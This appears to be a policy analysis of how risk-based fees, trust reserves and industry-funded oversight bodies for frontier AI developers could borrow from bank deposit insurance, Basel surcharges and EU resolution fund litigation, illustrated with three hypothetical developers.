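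The two aims also conflict over time, because contributions to a fund can stop once it reaches its target, while a charge meant as an incentive has to continue however much it has raised. The European Union's Single Resolution Fund, which uses contributions from banks to help restructure large ones that fail, has a target of 1 percent of covered deposits. Agence Europe's *EU banking sector will not be asked to contribute* (2026) reports that banks will owe nothing this year, for the third year in a row. Careful and reckless banks therefore both pay nothing, as most American banks did in the late 1990s.

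A regulator could keep premiums steep without building a large fund by refunding the money to developers in proportion to their frontier spending. The average rate across the three developers is 15.9 basis points. After the refund, B would pay a net $14.1 million, of which A would receive $11.3 million and C $2.8 million. Since the net sums are small, the regulator could multiply every rate by ten, which would raise B's net payment to $141 million.

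With so few payers, though, the refund weakens the incentive to improve. A accounts for 57 percent of the spending, so it gets back 57 cents of every dollar it pays in. A ten-point improvement cuts its fee by $21.6 million but also cuts its refund by $12.3 million, leaving a gain of only $9.3 million. The refund also rewards A and C for spending more on frontier models, whereas Trout argues for a charge that restrains activity.

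### Scoring developers against each other

The Basel method scores each bank by its share of a world total. A regulator could score each of the three developers by averaging its share of spending and its share of reach.

| Developer | Share of spending | Share of reach | Score | Score if C closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57.1% | 60% | 58.6% | 66.7% |
| B | 28.6% | 30% | 29.3% | 33.3% |
| C | 14.3% | 10% | 12.1% | |

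When C closes, A's score rises by 8 points, even though A has done nothing and the world has one fewer source of danger. The same effect is tiny among 75 or more banks. If a bank with 1 percent of the world total closes, the share of a bank with 4 percent rises to only 4.04 percent. The increase for A would be easier to defend if the fee were based on the harm from A disappearing, because customers now have fewer alternatives to it. But the fee concerns what A's models might do while A is in business.

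The score can also be wrong in the other direction. If a newcomer with $10 billion of spending took a tenth of all use from the three existing developers, in proportion to their shares, A's score would fall to 52 percent, although A's models would be as dangerous as before and the newcomer would add risk of its own.

Basel's thresholds would be too low to be useful here. A's 58.6 percent is 5,857 points on the Basel scale, where a bank becomes a G-SIB at 130. If a regulator extended the Basel steps upwards, A's surcharge would be 56.5 percent, and C's closure would raise it to 64.5 percent.

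The Federal Reserve deals with changing totals by fixing them. If a regulator fixed this year's industry totals, A would stay at 58.6 after C closed. But suppose the regulator measures computing capacity instead of spending. The developers start with the same shares as before, and each one's capacity grows 2.5 times a year while its reach stays the same.

| Developer | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
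|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58.6 | 101.4 | 208.6 | 476.4 |
| B | 29.3 | 50.7 | 104.3 | 238.2 |
| C | 12.1 | 22.9 | 49.6 | 116.6 |

By the third year the smallest developer scores twice what the largest scored at the start. The Federal Reserve's plan to lower its coefficients in line with GDP growth would offset little of this increase, since an economy growing 5 percent a year expands by only 16 percent in three years.

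Most of this drift is a side effect of economic growth for banks, but some of it is probably justified for AI, because more computing power usually produces more capable models. Nobody knows whether 15.6 times the capacity means twice the danger or fifty times. The FDIC's method partly avoids this question because it compares each developer's condition with fixed cutoffs, so growth affects the fee only through the spending that the rate multiplies.

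### What would go into the equal-harm equation?

The Federal Reserve's expected-impact equation sets a big bank's chance of failing, multiplied by the harm its failure would do, equal to the same product for a reference bank. Suppose C is the reference developer and the Basel-style scores measure harm. A disaster at A would do 4.8 times as much harm as one at C, so A's chance of causing one would have to be 4.8 times smaller. If C's chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, A's could be no more than about 1 in 4,800, and B's no more than 1 in 2,400.

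For banks, one more step turns that ratio into a capital requirement. The same formula gives surcharges of 3.4 percent for A and 1.9 percent for B, but these numbers are meaningless because its 2.18 describes the distribution of American banks' losses between 1987 and 2014. An AI version would need a curve that nobody has, showing how quickly the chance of catastrophe falls as a developer does more of something it controls, such as testing or security.

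A regulator could instead enter a probability and a harm directly and charge a developer the product.

| Annual chance of disaster | Expected harm if it costs $125 billion | Expected harm if it costs $500 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $12.5 million | $50 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $125 million | $500 million |
| 1 in 100 | $1.25 billion | $5 billion |

The largest figure is 400 times the smallest, and sensible experts could defend any of them. A survey like the one Trout proposes might narrow the range without showing which figure is right. Human extinction can't be entered in the calculation because it has no dollar figure.

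Dividing a total among the developers is much easier than deciding how large the total should be. If the regulator multiplies the performance score, a stand-in for probability, by reach, a stand-in for harm, A accounts for 47 percent of the risk, B for 41 percent and C for 12 percent. The straight-line fees divide the total in the same proportions to the nearest percent. A match that close is luck, since the figures are invented, but the FDIC's steeper curve only moves the split to 43, 46 and 11 percent. A legislature could reasonably set the total by judgment and use a formula to divide it.

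### What would capital absorb?

Lawmakers could follow the G-SIB surcharge and require developers to hold extra capital instead of paying a fee. A bank's capital absorbs losses on its own loans, which keeps the bank open and protects everyone who would suffer if it failed. In an AI disaster, though, outsiders bear the loss from the start, and more capital would not make A's models any less likely to help an attacker.

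Capital could pay claims after an accident and would give shareholders more to lose, but only if it kept its value. A's capital would probably consist largely of chips, data centers and models, which would all be worth much less if a government suspended sales. In a bankruptcy, people with damages claims are also usually paid after lenders who hold collateral. The useful form of capital is therefore a reserve of safe assets in a trust that only victims can draw on.

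Suppose A's investors expect a 12 percent return and the trust earns 4 percent. Every $1 billion in the trust then costs A $80 million a year, so the $52.4 million A would otherwise pay as an annual fee could support a reserve of $655 million. The full reserve would be available on the first day, whereas A's fees would take twelve and a half years to add up to that amount, and A would lose the money only if it caused harm. But the reserve would cover only about half of one percent of a $125 billion disaster, and B's victims could not draw on it as they could on a common fund that A had paid into.

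The case for a reserve is strongest for small developers. If A is worth $500 billion, it can already lose more than the disaster costs, so a reserve adds little to its caution. Shareholders of C, if it is worth $30 billion, don't bear the last $95 billion of the harm, but a trust guarantees that some money reaches the victims even if C's other assets are worthless. A fee works as a price on risk for all three developers, because the regulator can change it every quarter without requiring them to raise capital.

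Under either arrangement, victims bear nearly all of a very large loss unless the government pays. Pringle (2026) reports the US Treasury secretary's view that the government will not be a "liability shield" for AI companies (*If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). That view is hard to reconcile with a scheme like Trout's, in which developers pay fees and the government takes on their largest liabilities.

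### Showing a payer how the agency reached its bill

A fee also has to hold up in court. Europe has the most relevant experience, because banks have repeatedly sued over their payments to the Single Resolution Fund. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that runs the fund, adjusts each bank's contribution for risk by sorting banks into bins on a set of indicators, so a bank's bill depends partly on confidential data about its competitors.

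One of those banks, Landesbank Baden-Württemberg in Germany, challenged its bill for 2017. In 2020 the EU's General Court annulled the bill, partly because the bank couldn't check the calculation. The agency and the European Commission appealed. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-584/20 P and C-621/20 P* (2021) rejected the idea that a payer must always be able to verify the exact amount, because competitors' business secrets deserve protection. But the agency must still give the payer its method and enough information to understand in essence how it was treated relative to everyone else. The bank won anyway because the agency could have disclosed the limits of each bin in anonymised form and hadn't. Judges may also ask to see the confidential data.

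More than 3,700 institutions paid into the fund in 2016, according to the Single Resolution Board. That is enough to keep individual institutions anonymous, but three developers are too few. If a regulator tells A that it has 57.1 percent of frontier spending, A can work out from its own $40 billion that B and C together spend $30 billion. If C then closes and A's share becomes 66.7 percent, A knows that B spends exactly $20 billion. A bin containing one developer reveals that developer's range to anyone who can guess who is in it.

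EU law wouldn't bind an American regulator, but the arithmetic would be the same. With the FDIC's fixed cutoffs, A's fee depends only on A's own figures, so the regulator can show A every step without revealing anyone else's. This may be the best argument for the FDIC's method over Basel's.

Banks have won on other grounds too. The General Court annulled three banks' 2016 bills over procedural flaws. It later annulled the 2021 bills of seven French and German institutions because the Single Resolution Board hadn't given sufficient reasons for the fund's overall target that year, though the board notes that the court found no flaw in the substance.

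An AI fund could easily repeat the problem behind a dispute over the 2022 and 2023 bills. The law required the bank fund to reach its target in eight years, by the end of 2023, and limited each year's contributions to 12.5 percent of the target. Eight years at that limit add up to exactly 100 percent, which left no room for the target to grow. Covered deposits jumped from 2020 onwards, the target rose with them, and the agency exceeded the limit. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Opinions of the Advocate General at the Court* (2026), Dean Spielmann, an adviser to the court, accepted that nobody could have foreseen the jump but concluded that the limit was still binding. His September opinion does not bind the judges, who had yet to rule. He would let the disputed bills stand until the agency replaces them, for at most 30 months.

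AI spending could grow much faster than deposits. Suppose an AI fund had a target of 10 percent of annual frontier spending, which came to $7 billion in the first year, and the same annual limit of 12.5 percent of the current target. If spending grew by half every year, the fund would hold about $43 billion in the eighth year, or 36 percent of its $120 billion target, even if every developer paid the maximum. Lawmakers would do better to drop either the deadline or the annual limit.

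### Who would send the bill?

American proposals in 2026 centred on a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers. The brokers pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a similar body to test the most powerful models before release. He wrote that its funding would have to be substantial and come mostly from industry, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

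The administration was considering its own watchdog for top AI models, but it was unclear how the new agency would be funded (Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). A draft executive order circulated inside the government and then stalled (The Information, *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead without it, hoping to launch their own body, with no government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, September 2026). Its planned name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

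The charges in the most detailed funding plan do not vary with risk. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes an assessment on compute providers, the companies that rent out computing power, who would pass the cost on to their customers. The law would set a minimum and a maximum as a percentage of compute spending, so that the body would have enough money to operate but could not grow without limit. Foreign developers that use American data centers would also contribute, and no single developer could threaten to withhold a large part of the budget.

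Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so a staff of 100 would cost about $100 million. The House draft would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests models, $300 million over three years, or $100 million a year. The hypothetical schedule's $111.5 million would therefore be about enough to pay for inspectors, but far too little for a disaster fund.

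A levy collected through compute providers would not distinguish careful developers from careless ones. If the three developers' compute bills were proportional to their frontier spending, a $100 million budget would cost them $57 million, $29 million and $14 million. Divided in the same proportions as the risk-based fees, it would cost them $47 million, $41 million and $12 million. B would pay $12 million a year less under the compute levy, which does not charge it for carelessness. A regulator could use both, covering its staff with the compute levy and charging developers a separate fee for risk.

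Developers would put pressure on whoever grades them. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which were paid by the companies whose bonds they rated. They would let developers fund shared testing tools, but would use only money from outside the industry to define what counts as safe. They also want developers to commit funding and model access together for several years, so that a company can't withdraw either after a bad result.

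*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would keep the grading with the government, which might later also accredit private examiners. Developers' examination fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and a cap would limit the share of an examiner's revenue that came from any one developer. With three developers, the cap could not be below a third, because an examiner with no other clients would get at least that share from one of them.

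Developers would have reason to lobby over the formula itself. If A persuaded the body to drop the severity factor, A's fee would fall from $52.4 million to $38 million, C's would rise from $13.1 million to $18.5 million, and B's would stay the same. A could defend the change as a simplification. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and a fee schedule that the largest developers wrote for everyone would invite the same accusation.

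To protect against this, Thomas proposes a board with more independent members than industry members. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. The supervising agency would have to approve every rule, and it would decide which companies the rules cover, rather than leaving that to the self-regulatory body. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, Steele (2026) gives self-regulatory bodies a narrower role and argues that they can't replace public oversight.

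In the United States, a president could press a public agency to improve a favoured company's score. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, points out that since a Supreme Court decision in June, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the president. Gadinis proposes a body modelled on the international accounting board, whose full-time members gave up their ties to firms and draw their salaries from a foundation they don't control. Outside auditors would check developers against the body's standards. This would suit the performance score better than the spending figure, because the score depends on judgment, while an ordinary auditor can check spending.

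Regulators might collect some of the necessary data for other reasons. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would use compute, revenue and expenditure to determine which developers it covers, and would require an annual independent audit of their compliance (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Frontier Act Section by Section*, 2026). A regulator that has to know a developer's expenditure to decide whether the law applies would already have something close to an assessment base.

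A risk-based fee would work only if membership were compulsory, as it is in Thomas's plan. In a voluntary body, B would pay the highest rate and so have the strongest reason to leave. If B left, the body would lose 41 percent of its income and its right to inspect the least careful of the three developers.
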